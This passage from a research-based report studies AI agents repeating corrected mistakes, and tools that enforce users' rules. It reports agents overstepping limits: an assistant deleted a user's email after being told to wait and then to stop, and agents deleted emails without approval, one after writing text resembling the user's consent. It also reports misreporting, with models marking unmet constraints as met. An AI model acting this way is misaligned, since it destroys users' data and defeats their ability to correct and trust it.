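The researchers also tested the message and the edit separately, using four of the models and one run per task. Messages alone changed the share of solved tasks by between −2 and +3 points. Edits alone lowered it for every model, by 1 to 9.5 points. Adding a message to the edit raised the share for GLM 5.1 and lowered it for the other three, compared with the edit alone. These messages defended a mistake, whereas a developer who writes "I changed the week to start on Monday" gives the agent accurate information, so the results don't show that users should avoid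 mentioning their edits.

### What this implies for good edits

The experiment deliberately tested an extreme case, in which the user's edits were wrong, so undoing them was usually right. Across the nine models, those that revised or removed the edit more often tended to lose less. Overruling the user as readily would do harm in the calendar example, where Monday is the user's preference.

Tan and colleagues also tested helpful edits, giving seven models a small, correct step towards the repair after they had started changing the same code. The share of solved tasks changed by only −0.1 points on average, while wrong edits lowered it by 7.2 points for the same models. Someone else changing a file therefore doesn't by itself make agents perform worse. But the score depended only on whether the task's tests passed. An agent that deleted the user's step and wrote its own could have scored just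 as well, so the result doesn't show that helpful edits survive.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, checked whether valid work survived. They let an agent work on a task up to a set point, saved its state, and ran it twice from there, once with a change to the project or the task and once without. The benchmark has 120 scenarios covering 12 kinds of change. In one kind, a user adds valid code in the part of the file that the agent is about to edit, and the agent has to finish its task while preserving the behavior of the user's code.

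Among 17 systems, Kimi K3 scored 63.5% on these user edits and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.8%. A system normally earned credit only if it succeeded both with and without the edit, so some of the missed credit comes from tasks it would have failed anyway. These two systems therefore lost users' edits in at most about 40% of cases, and possibly far fewer.

Two of the published cases, both with GPT-5.6 Sol, had different outcomes. In the first, a maintainer added a lock (code that stops two processes from interfering with each other) around the function that the agent had to repair. The agent checked who had made the changes, reread the function, and changed only the faulty condition, leaving the lock in place.

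In the second case, a collaborator added a shared rule to Django, a framework for building websites, for when certain database changes can cancel each other out. The agent's first version used the rule. A few steps later, it deleted the rule and wrote the comparison directly into its own code. All 39 of the task's original tests passed because none of them covered the collaborator's work, so a user who relied on them would not have seen the loss.

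Huang and colleagues also tested three aids on five systems, adding them one at a time. They told the agent that something had changed, then gave it a way to look up the current state, and then removed the conversation from before the change. Together these raised scores by 6 to 9 points, but only to between 11% and 18%. Removing the conversation helped most for four of the five systems. That fits the explanation that old copies in the context mislead agents, although removing the conversation also removes outdated plans. The scores cover all 12 kinds of change, most of which were harder than the user edits, so they are weak evidence of how much the aids would help with a hand-edited file.

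### What read-before-write checks catch

Some harnesses guard against edits based on old copies of a file. Claude Code's editing tools won't change an existing file if the agent hasn't read it in the session, or if it has changed on disk since the agent read it. In the calendar example, the rewrite would fail, and the agent would have to read the file again and would find Monday there. Claude Code also adds a note to the context when a file changes, as explained earlier.

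Codex CLI compares text instead. Its patches quote some existing lines, and a patch fails if the harness can't find those lines in the file. A patch that quoted the Sunday line would fail, but one that quoted only the line about weekends would succeed and leave Monday unchanged. Codex CLI apparently doesn't tell the model when a file has changed outside the session, so the agent may not learn about the edit until a patch fails.

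Both checks apply to the editing tools, so an agent bypasses them when it changes files with shell commands, such as `git checkout` or a command that writes a whole new file. The agents in Tan and colleagues' experiment worked only through a shell, so they had neither check, and we can't tell from the results how much the checks would have helped.

Rereading the project doesn't help if the agent sees the user's edit and removes it anyway. In the Django case, the benchmark's check showed that the agent had looked at the project after the collaborator's change and before its own first edit, but it still deleted the rule.

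Fixes that the agent wrote and the developer approved have even less protection, because the agent's copy of the file is up to date. If the agent later rewrites the build script and puts npm back, the file hasn't changed since the agent last read or wrote it, so the edit goes through.

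## What happens with agents that run email, browsers and desktops?

When a coding agent undoes a fix, the developer can often recover it, because git keeps earlier versions and a failing test may reveal the loss. Agents that run email, browsers and desktop programs usually have neither version history nor tests. Suppose an agent answers a supplier with "reply all" and mistakenly copies in a customer. The user tells it to reply only to the sender, but twenty messages later it uses "reply all" again. The command works, so no error appears, and the user can't unsend the email.

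Checking the finished task may not reveal the harm either. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested desktop agents on long office, research and creative tasks. Some tasks had separate checks for side effects that the ordinary score could miss. In one case, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, but also exposed a secret key from one of the project's files.

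These agents also fill their context quickly, because the harness typically sends the model a screenshot or the text of the page at each step, and the model responds with a click, typing or a command. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task. A correction typed early in a session that long is a small part of a context that holds hundreds of screens.

### An inbox cleared against instructions

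In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, had started deleting her email without permission. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email in some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to".

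Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes the exchange from Yue's screenshots. The agent proposed to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue told it not to, then told it to stop. The agent then wrote that it would keep looping until it had cleared everything old, and she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes there.

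Accounts differ on how much of Yue's inbox the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that she lost all of it, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost a large part. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt. Yue's post, which Krebs on Security (2026) quotes, describes watching the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox", which doesn't establish how much it deleted.

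Yue had used the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. This is plausible, but she made the diagnosis after the fact. Windows Central also quotes her as saying she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand, and hadn't yet worked out whether she had missed something. The archiving the agent was already doing may also have contributed, since the compaction summary could easily have extended that job to the real inbox.

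Compaction of the original instruction can't by itself explain why the agent carried on, because Yue's messages telling it to stop came later. Either the harness had not yet passed those messages to the model, or the model received them and continued anyway. Only the second would be a failure to follow a correction.

### Recreating the incident

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could produce this behaviour. They gave gpt-oss-120b a simulated inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens) and asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, with the rule "don't act until I tell you to". The agent could list, read, send and delete emails and search the contacts. Deleting an email moved it to the trash and required no approval, so the rule was the only safeguard against premature deletions.

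Each listing returned up to 25 emails with their full text, so about a dozen listings filled 100,000 tokens. At that point the harness compacted the context once, using the same summary prompt as OpenClaw. A scripted user then told the agent to carry on, using one of five phrases such as "Continue." or "Keep going.", none of which authorised a deletion.

The researchers ran the task up to compaction with 20 random seeds and continued from each summary once with each phrase, which gave 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of the sessions it deleted at least one email afterward. When the researchers repeated the continuations with the rule restated in the first message after the summary, the agent deleted at least one email in 13 sessions.

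The summary had kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the other 75. From these counts we can work out how often the agent broke the rule in each case:

| Did the summary keep the rule? | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| No | 75 | 28 | 37% |

The agent was more than four times as likely to delete email when the summary omitted the rule. Even without the rule, it left the inbox alone in 47 of 75 sessions, presumably because the user had originally asked only for suggestions.

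The comparison rests on limited data because the 25 sessions come from just five summaries. If any one of those summaries had led the agent to delete email every time, the rate would have been at least 20% instead of 8%. Summaries that drop the rule may also differ in other ways. In one session the researchers describe, the summary had changed the job to deleting promotional and spam email, and the agent then deleted ten messages.

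The test with the restated rule is better evidence that the missing rule mattered, because the agent continued from the same 20 summaries both times. Restating the rule cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half but didn't eliminate them. In one of the 13, the agent wrote something that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

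Restating the rule worked almost every time in the earlier free-response test. The inbox sessions may have gone worse because they lasted much longer. The agent got the reminder once, at the start, and could then keep working until its context filled up again or it reached 800 turns. This explanation would fit the evidence that a correction works best on the next reply, but the researchers did not report when in the sessions the deletions happened.

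The zero before compaction may understate the true rate. All 100 sessions grew out of 20 initial runs, and zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 17%. The agent had also seen at most about two-thirds of the inbox before compaction. Deleting email is a more natural next step once the agent has finished reading, so some of the rise from 0 to 30 may reflect the stage of the task. The study did not include an agent that finished the inbox without compaction, which would have been a useful comparison.

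The experiment shows that an agent can break a standing rule after compaction, but it used only one model, which worked through text tools instead of a screen. The scripted user never objected to anything, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent repeats a mistake after a correction.

### When people step in

No published study appears to have measured how often a screen-operating agent repeats a mistake its user has corrected. The closest studies record when and why people take over from web agents.

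*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) is a browser extension in which an agent and a person share a task. The agent highlights the button or field it is about to use and explains why. If the user does nothing for five seconds, the extension carries out the action. The user can instead reject it, do a few steps by hand, and let the agent resume. The extension adds the user's clicks and typing to the agent's history so the agent can take them into account.

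Three of the researchers tried this on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites. GPT-4o alone completed 48% of the tasks, the people alone 89%, and the two together 95%. In the shared sessions, people did 1.1 of the 7.5 steps on average. They often stepped in when the agent kept repeating an invalid action, or when it made an obvious error such as opening "Customers" to look for an order.

In these interventions, users correct the agent by acting. The agent can see that the user opened "Orders", but not that it should look there for orders from now on. The study doesn't report whether the agent made the same error again after resuming, and there were few chances to find out, because people intervened an average of 0.73 times per task with GPT-4o and most tasks were only a few steps long. The model is also old, and the users had built the system.

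*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by several of the same researchers, used outside participants. Twenty people each did 20 tasks with the same kind of agent, 10 that were the same for everyone and 10 that they chose themselves. On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. The human share is much larger in the paper's totals of 2,748 agent actions and 1,476 human actions, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

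Participants said they stepped in when the agent was stuck in a loop or ignored something they had asked for, such as shoes under $100, and when they noticed they had forgotten to mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste. Some took control before anything had gone wrong, to prevent mistakes they couldn't undo, particularly when they were redoing a task because of earlier errors. This last behavior is the most relevant here, because these users evidently expected the agent to fail again. The researchers don't say how many people took control early or whether the agent would have repeated the error.

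The participants fell into four groups by how they intervened, and these differences make repeated mistakes hard to count from logs. One group never intervened, so its logs contain no corrections even when the agent made mistakes. Another usually stepped in late and finished the task by hand, which left the agent no chance to repeat the mistake. Only the other two groups, which regularly handed control back, would produce many sessions in which the agent could repeat a corrected mistake.

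The researchers also trained models to predict when a user would step in. The best was right on 85.3% of steps, but so was a rule that always predicted no intervention, because users left most steps alone. The best model scored 0.30 out of 1 on a measure of how well it identified the interventions themselves. Even so, a version of the extension that asked for input only when its model predicted an intervention got ratings 36.8% higher on average than the original. Only four of the 16 people who rated it were among the original 20, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two versions. The ratings covered effort, control and speed, among other things, but not whether the agent repeated its mistakes.

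### Repeated actions in long desktop tasks

Current agents do well on short desktop tasks. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), the best agents had scored above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a widely used set of such tasks, by July 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and many involve several programs. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts in an email account, charges on a bank's website and an earlier report. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

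The researchers had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour in one run per task for each of four models, and people verified the labels. One label covers runs in which the agent kept retrying, resetting, checking or changing its strategy without learning enough to make progress. Another covers runs in which it departed from the instructions, lost track of one of the task's constraints or worked on the wrong thing.

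| Model | Repeated attempts without progress | Drifted from the task or its constraints | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 95.4% | 81.5% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.7% | 53.7% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 41.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5% | 48.1% | 13.0% |

These figures show how many runs contained the behaviour, not how much of each run it took up. In a separate analysis of how agents spent their steps, repeated attempts rarely accounted for more than 2% of any model's steps. Opus 4.7 had the second-highest rate of repetition but completed the most tasks of the four models, so many of these episodes must have been brief or harmless.

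GPT-5.5's lower rate may come partly from working mainly through code and files. Only 27% of its runs were labelled as involving significant clicking and typing, against 68% to 81% for the other three models. It was also much less likely to misread the screen (20% of runs, against 46% to 61%). Misreading probably causes some of the repetition, because an agent that misjudges where a button is may click the wrong spot several times. However, the four models differ in many other ways, and GPT-5.5 labelled its own runs as well as the other models'.

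None of these repetitions followed a user's objection. The benchmark's simulated user answers only when the agent asks a question. In ten tasks, an email or chat message can arrive while the agent is working and change what it needs to do, such as a new email that affects the expense claim. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each earned about 45% of the partial credit on these tasks, slightly less than their average of about 49% across the whole benchmark. The agent has to notice such a message itself, whereas a correction the user types to the agent goes straight into its context.

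## What does a repeated mistake cost the user?

If the agent runs npm install again after being told not to, the developer has to notice it, explain the rule again and undo the work. They then have to decide how closely to watch later installs, which takes time even if the agent never uses npm again.

### Noticing, explaining, undoing and checking

A mistake that produces an error is easy to notice, but an extra lockfile may cause no trouble for days. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective with no visible sign. Participants often felt very confident while missing the hidden defects, partly because they ran only generic checks. A developer who has already corrected the npm mistake knows what to look for and would probably do better.

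Retyping a rule takes seconds, but it is irritating. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) asked 12 heavy chatbot users which corrections they retyped most, and one answered, "I kept retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted". The survey asked specifically about frustrations, so it can't show how common they are. Correcting the agent again can also take longer than the first time if the developer tries to find out why the rule failed.

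How much work it takes to undo a mistake depends on how much the agent has built on it. In *SWE-chat*, the median Claude Code turn lasts about 20 seconds, so a developer who is watching usually loses little work. But about one turn in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more. If the agent mistakenly runs npm early in such a turn, the developer may have to retest a whole calendar against different package versions.

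Users already spend time checking agents' work, and a repeated mistake gives them a reason to check more. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on open-source projects they had contributed to. The developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts and reviewed the diff after 67% of the responses that changed code. Most were new to Cursor and all knew a researcher was watching, so they may have checked more than usual. In a survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents, although 83% said agents reduced their workload.

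### A formula with invented numbers

The expected cost of a corrected mistake over the rest of a project is roughly:

Expected cost = n × p × c + m

Here n is the number of later opportunities to repeat the mistake, p is the chance of a repeat at each one, c is the cost of noticing, explaining and undoing one repeat, and m is the total cost of checking.

Suppose the agent will install 40 more packages. Checking an install takes the developer 20 seconds, or about 13 minutes for all 40. If the agent repeats the corrected mistake, the developer loses 12 minutes if they catch it at once and 60 minutes if they find it days later. The chance of a repeat is either 1.9% or 0.1% per install, as in the earlier example about trained habits. All of these numbers are invented.

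| Chance of npm per install | Does the developer check? | Expected cost of repeats | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | Yes | 9.1 min | 13.3 min | 22.5 min |
| 1.9% | No | 45.6 min | 0 | 45.6 min |
| 0.1% | Yes | 0.5 min | 13.3 min | 13.8 min |
| 0.1% | No | 2.4 min | 0 | 2.4 min |

Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a repeat is 1.9% but not when it is 0.1%, and the two strategies break even at about 0.7%. But the developer doesn't know the true chance and can't learn much about it from a few correct installs. Even after 40 in a row without npm, they could rule out only chances above about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out anything above 0.7% would take about 430 in a row. So a developer may sensibly keep checking a rule that the agent would have followed anyway, and in the first row of the table the checking is a greater burden than the repeats.

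The average loss is misleading when a single repeated mistake could be disastrous. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of deleting a database at each of ten steps, and recovery takes two working days, the expected loss is about ten minutes. But about one developer in 100 would lose two days, and the rest would lose nothing.

### How much damage the logs show

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the worst damage in each of their 16,118 episodes.

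| Damage | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08% |
| Only the developer's effort or trust | 90.50% |
| Damage to the code or system, easily reversed | 8.44% |
| Damage to the code or system, hard to reverse | 0.07% |
| Not visible in the log | 0.91% |

An agent that keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it to stop wastes the developer's effort but does no damage. An unwanted npm install probably counts as easily reversed damage, because it changes the project but the developer can revert the change.

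Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of them the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation or rewriting a project's git history and deleting uncommitted work. The 11 include the passwordless login case described earlier, in which the agent prepared to delete a user database again. The developer had to revert the code and recover the lost state by hand, and then told the agent to stop making changes and only plan a safe recovery.

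The severity labels are among the least reliable in the study. GPT-5.4 matched the researchers' agreed label on 64% of 100 test episodes, and the two researchers had initially agreed with each other on 71%. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the analysis on 500 sessions, its labels differed from GPT-5.4's mainly on whether an episode caused only extra effort or easily reversed damage. Under both models, less than 2% of episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, so the finding that such damage is rare is fairly safe. The 90.50% could be off by several points.

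Repeated mistakes may do more harm on the command line than in editors. Among episodes with damage, 31.03% of those on the command line affected the wider project and 7.82% affected something outside it, such as a live website, compared with 12.70% and 1.60% in editors. Tang and colleagues warn that the damage stays small partly because developers catch mistakes early, and that catching them is harder when agents work alone for longer.

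### Why "unresolved" does not mean "unfixed"

Only 9.33% of the episodes were visibly resolved in the conversation. Of these, the agent fixed the problem after an objection in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in the remaining 2.99%.

The other 90.67% have an unknown outcome and did not necessarily fail. The labelling instructions made "unknown" the default unless the evidence contained a clear sign of a fix. GPT-5.4 judged outcomes from the same short records it used to identify causes, which the researchers had designed mainly to document the problem. Suppose the developer types "I said pnpm", the agent redoes the install, and the developer asks for the next feature. Nobody has written that the problem is solved, so the episode could easily be labelled unknown. Developers are also more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. The true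 share of fixed problems could be anywhere from 9% to nearly all.

The 91.49% figure also doesn't measure how often agents need a user to correct them, because the data leave out most mistakes that agents noticed and fixed unprompted. Agents did better when the computer reported the problem. They themselves corrected about a fifth of the malformed or misdirected commands that had a visible resolution.

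### Interruptions, pushback and discarded code

*SWE-chat* reports that, as of September 2026, users in its Claude Code sessions interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its work in 45.7%. Together, interruptions and pushback affected 50.2% of prompts. Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in only about 3% of turns.

Much of this pushback is not about repeated mistakes, and some of it isn't about mistakes at all. The model that labelled the messages had instructions to count a change of direction, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as a correction. On 100 messages that people had also labelled, it agreed with them 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback. An interruption can also save work. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent had just finished a plan, so the user could redirect it before it changed any code.

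In the 47.7% of sessions where the researchers could match the code to a commit without ambiguity, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into users' commits. Most of the rest is code that users left out, and about 8% is code that the agent itself replaced. *SWE-chat* notes that agents typically replace their own code after the user objects and asks for a new version, so this 8% is the part most closely tied to corrections. Excluding it raises the survival rate to 65.4%.

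Tang and colleagues cite lower figures from the April release of *SWE-chat*, 41% for pushback and 44% for surviving code. The September release covers 707 repositories, up from 205, and a smaller share of its sessions comes from Claude Code. The rise in surviving code may therefore reflect different projects and tools as much as better agents.

### Why most sessions still count as successes

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated the success of each session in *SWE-chat* from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. Two people who rated 100 sessions gave similar scores, averaging at least 50 on 88 of them.

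This is compatible with pushback on nearly half of all turns, because the rating covers a whole session and pushback is counted per message. A developer can object in every second message and still end up with a working calendar, partly because of those objections. The scoring instructions let a session with meaningful progress score from 50 to 69 even if the user had to correct the agent repeatedly about one thing. They also tell the model to treat a repeated correction as a sign of inefficiency, so a repeat can lower the score without making the session a failure. *SWE-chat* publishes only the overall scores, which don't show how many sessions contained a repeat.

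Some sessions do fail this way. In one that scored 10, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting after the user had corrected it.

The ratings are probably too high for agent use in general, because a session isn't saved if the user abandons the agent's output entirely. The average score is 73.2, but *SWE-chat* estimates that it would be 65.9 if abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and scored zero, and 51.2 if they made up 30%. The data may therefore miss users who gave up because the agent kept repeating a mistake.

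### Correcting, restarting or taking over

The developers whom Kumar and colleagues observed usually tried to correct the agent. They sent 269 prompts while working on 33 reported problems, and 52% of the prompts that asked for code changes asked the agent to refine something it had already done. They rejected its changes only 10% of the time, stopped it early in 11% of prompts, and went back to an earlier point in the conversation in 15% of the problems.

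Participants wrote some code by hand in 14 of the 33 problems, and in ten of those they only edited what the agent had written. Developers probably take over more often outside the study, because the researchers had asked participants to try the agent for everything and make only small manual changes. Participants who wrote some code themselves solved 11 of 14 problems, against 5 of 15 for those who wrote none, excluding four problems they dropped for outside reasons. This doesn't prove that taking over helps, since developers may write code by hand when a problem is nearly finished.

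One participant thought continuing to correct the agent could waste time and that it was better to explain the task in more detail or go back to an earlier point. Another lost confidence because the agent would reverse a change as soon as they said it was wrong. If an agent does this so easily, the user can't tell whether the agent has found a real error.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which developers review the work, prompt the agent again or fix the problem themselves, and then review the result. They tend to take over when a change is quick to make by hand or when they expect more prompting to be inefficient. They have good reason to expect that when an agent has failed to follow the same correction twice. If they take over, the repeated mistake takes up only the time they need to do the job themselves, but they lose the agent's help with it.

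Users may therefore fix many repeated mistakes by hand, leaving no record in the chat log. The 2025 study used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and doesn't report how many of the refinements repeated an earlier correction.

### Measuring the work of correction

None of the 2026 studies described here reports the minutes spent on repeated corrections, though some ask developers about this work or count it. In the survey behind *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 21% of respondents mentioned the burden of prompting, managing context and steering agents. Another 18% mentioned the burden of verifying the output, which sometimes took longer than the time saved. Among technical staff who used agents, 31% said that agents had increased their cognitive load and 51% said that agents had reduced it. Their answers had almost no correlation with the hours they reported saving, so time alone is probably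 a poor measure of the burden.

Software engineers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reported spending slightly more time on code review and less on testing. These are their impressions, and developers can badly misjudge their own speed. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) summarises an experiment in which developers believed Cursor had made them 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. They spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI-written code. That figure covers all clean-up, not just fixing repeated mistakes, and the agent was much less capable than current ones.

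*SWE-Together* (2026) counts corrections from a simulated user based on real sessions. Each explicit correction adds 1 to an agent's score and each milder nudge adds 0.2. The score would be 5 whether a user corrected five different mistakes or the same mistake five times, although repeating the same correction would probably make the user much angrier.

*SecondChance* (2026) comes closest to isolating repeated mistakes. It tests whether agents can recover from errors in benchmark tasks and records whether corrected errors come back. In one group of runs, agents had help from a plan but later undid their correction in 13 of 84 runs on one benchmark, 4 of 58 on a second and 1 of 26 on a third. When the harness supplied the correction, agents undid it in 20 of 180 runs (11%).

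*SecondChance* counts the calls to the agent that a recovery takes. On two of the benchmarks, the median was 7 to 12 calls. Including failed attempts, GPT-6.1-sol took 21 calls per complete recovery and Llama-3.3-70B took 415, because most of Llama's attempts failed.

The 11% can't be used as p in the formula, because it is a rate per run and p is the chance per opportunity. If each run had offered ten opportunities to undo the correction, p would be about 1.2%. The formula also needs the minutes a user spends reading, explaining and checking for each repeat, which a count of agent calls doesn't include.

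## What keeps a corrected mistake from coming back?

The remedy depends on why the mistake came back. If compaction dropped the user's rule to use pnpm, the agent needs the rule back in its context. If the agent ran npm while the rule was still there, repeating it changes little, and a program that blocks the command will probably help more.

### Keeping a rule through compaction

Wang and colleagues tested a way to preserve rules without relying on the model that writes the summary. Each time the user sends a message, a separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, receives that message, the agent's previous reply, and a list of the rules collected so far. The reply is there only to explain references such as "do that going forward", and the list only to prevent duplicates.

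The small model then checks whether the message contains a lasting rule, which its prompt defines as an instruction that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If the instruction clearly meets that test, the model writes it as one sentence and quotes a few of the user's words as evidence. It leaves out unclear cases. The harness keeps the list of rules outside the conversation, so compaction can't shorten it, and adds the list after the summary when it compacts the context.

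The table compares this extractor with the average of six ordinary ways of shortening the context, two of which write no summary.

| Measure | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules kept by the shortened context alone | 11.6% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Rules kept in the extractor's list | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |
| Compliance with the shortened context alone | 54.4% | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Compliance with the list added | 96.2% | 96.3% | 93.4% |
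| Compliance when the researchers repeated the rule | 98.4% | 96.0% | 94.4% |

The more explicit summary prompt described earlier helped much less. It kept fewer than 40% of the rules on the chats, and compliance rose only to 65.5% with one model and 71.2% with another. The extractor is also fast because it reads only the user's messages, and it took at most 13 seconds for a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

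The extractor may do worse on real corrections than on the test rules. Its prompt tells the model to ignore "one-off corrections", and the model could easily mistake "use pnpm, not npm", typed just after a wrong command, for one. By default, the test rules began with "For the rest of this session", which makes it much easier to tell that they should be saved. A developer could make this equally clear by writing "from now on, use pnpm". Wang and colleagues don't report how often the extractor saved instructions meant for a single task. Saving those would leave the agent with rules nobody intended.

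The list also misses corrections that users make through their actions, such as undoing an edit by hand. The published procedure adds rules but has no step for removing them, so if the developer later switched to npm, the list could contain both the old instruction and the new one. The list also keeps a rule available without ensuring that the agent follows it. The compliance test asked the model one question right after the list, whereas the agent in the inbox experiment worked for many turns and sometimes deleted email even after the researchers had restated the rule.

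A rule in the main CLAUDE.md gets similar protection without a second model, because Claude Code rereads that file after compaction. The rule also reaches new sessions and ordinary subagents, while the extractor's list, as tested, covers one session. But the extractor needs no extra work from users, who have to decide for themselves which corrections belong in CLAUDE.md and write them there. The file doesn't guarantee compliance either, since the agents in McMillan's experiment followed a CLAUDE.md rule only about two-thirds of the time.

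Saving the whole conversation did not improve agents' scores when Salle and colleagues tested it on reproducing research papers. Before each compaction, their software wrote every message, tool call and result to a file, and the summary gave the file's location. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same with the file as without it, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The comparison used only three papers with two runs each, so the fall may be partly noise.

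These are task scores, and the experiment didn't measure whether the file helped agents keep rules. It probably wouldn't help much, because an agent that has lost the pnpm rule has no reason to search an old transcript for it. The agent would notice if it needed a function's name, but it can finish the task without noticing that it has forgotten a prohibition.

### Stopping the command before it runs

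When the agent in the pnpm session tries to run `npm install` at turn forty-three, the harness can pass the command to a hook before running it. The hook detects npm and rejects the command with a message such as "This project uses pnpm. Run pnpm add instead." The harness adds that message to the context as the command's result, so it is part of the model's input on the next call.

The hook blocks the command and repeats the rule at the end of the context, where models follow rules best. It would work equally well whether the summary had dropped the rule, the model had ignored it, or a habit from training had outweighed it. The read-before-write checks in Claude Code's editing tools work on the same principle, while Kiro's tool rewrites a wrong command instead of refusing it.

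The hook's message matters because a blocked agent may look for a workaround, as the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment did with a read-only folder. If the hook only blocks the command, the agent might download the calendar package by hand. A message that also names the permitted command gives the agent an easier way to finish.

Writing a hook for every correction takes time. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes software that generates checks from an instruction file. The software divides the file by its headings, so "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. A language model rewrites each rule as a complete sentence and sorts it by type. Claude Code then writes a short Python program to test for violations. Developers can read, edit or switch off this program.

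For rules about commands, ContextCov creates a small program called `npm` and places it in a folder that the shell searches before the one with the real npm. When the agent types `npm install`, the shell runs this substitute, which runs the checks and then either prints the rule and stops or passes the command to the real npm. This also catches a command that first changes folder and then calls npm, which would get past the simple script from AI Hero. It would miss a command that gives the real program's full path.

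Other checks examine the code itself, including how it is written and which parts of the project import which others. If a check finds a violation, the agent receives the rule and the violation's location and can try again.

Sharma tested the system on 300 bug reports from 12 Python projects. The projects had no instruction files when the bugs were reported, so a language model wrote one for each project from its documentation and settings. GPT-5.2 then attempted every task with the file alone, with feedback from a second model that reviewed its work, and with feedback from ContextCov's checks. It received up to five rounds of feedback in the last two cases.

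| Result | File alone | File and reviewing model | File and ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code with no detected violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

The comparison favours ContextCov because the same generated checks both guided the agent and scored its final code. An agent with five chances to satisfy a check should do better on it than one that never had access to it, even when the check implements the rule incorrectly. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code and confirmed 82.8% of them.

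Even so, some of the improvement is solid. The violations left after ContextCov's feedback all concerned how the code was written, not commands or project structure. Blocking a forbidden command is much simpler than getting an agent to rewrite its code.

The 50.3% for the reviewing model is doubtful. Sharma reports that the executable checks found 151 clean results and an average of 1.01 violations in that group, and gives exactly the same numbers for a separate test in which the reviewing model itself rated the code. Two different methods are unlikely to match so exactly, so one set of results may have replaced the other by mistake. The comparison with the file alone doesn't have this problem.

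These runs measured whether agents followed rules that were there from the start, and none included a correction from a user. A correction such as "use pnpm, not npm" would become the same kind of check, but the runs didn't test the harder step of turning a user's remark into a rule with the right scope.

### Making the agent show its evidence

A check can also require proof. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. After the agent writes a plan, the tool attaches the developer's rules to the steps where they apply. In one example, the agent planned to add categories to a database. The tool added a step for updating the existing records and an instruction to ask the user before choosing a new colour.

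The agent must then prove that it has followed each rule before it can mark a step as finished. It submits the relevant code and unit tests (small programs that each test one part of the code). The developer can read this evidence and attach a note if the agent applied a rule badly. At the end of the session, a language model uses the notes to make the rules more precise.

In an evaluation of 36 coding sessions, agents followed 80% of the rules with a tool that attaches rules to the current step, and 51% without it. One reason may be that an attached rule is close to the point where the agent acts, while a rule in an instruction file may be far back in the context.

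The evidence still comes from the agent. In Kruthof's experiment, when a model's proposal departed from a constraint, the model almost always marked that constraint as met anyway. Passing a unit test is harder than ticking a box, but an agent that has misunderstood the rule could write a test with the same misunderstanding. The tool also uses an instruction file to tell the agent to submit evidence, so the agent could in principle skip this step as it skips other instructions.

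### Corrections that no program can check
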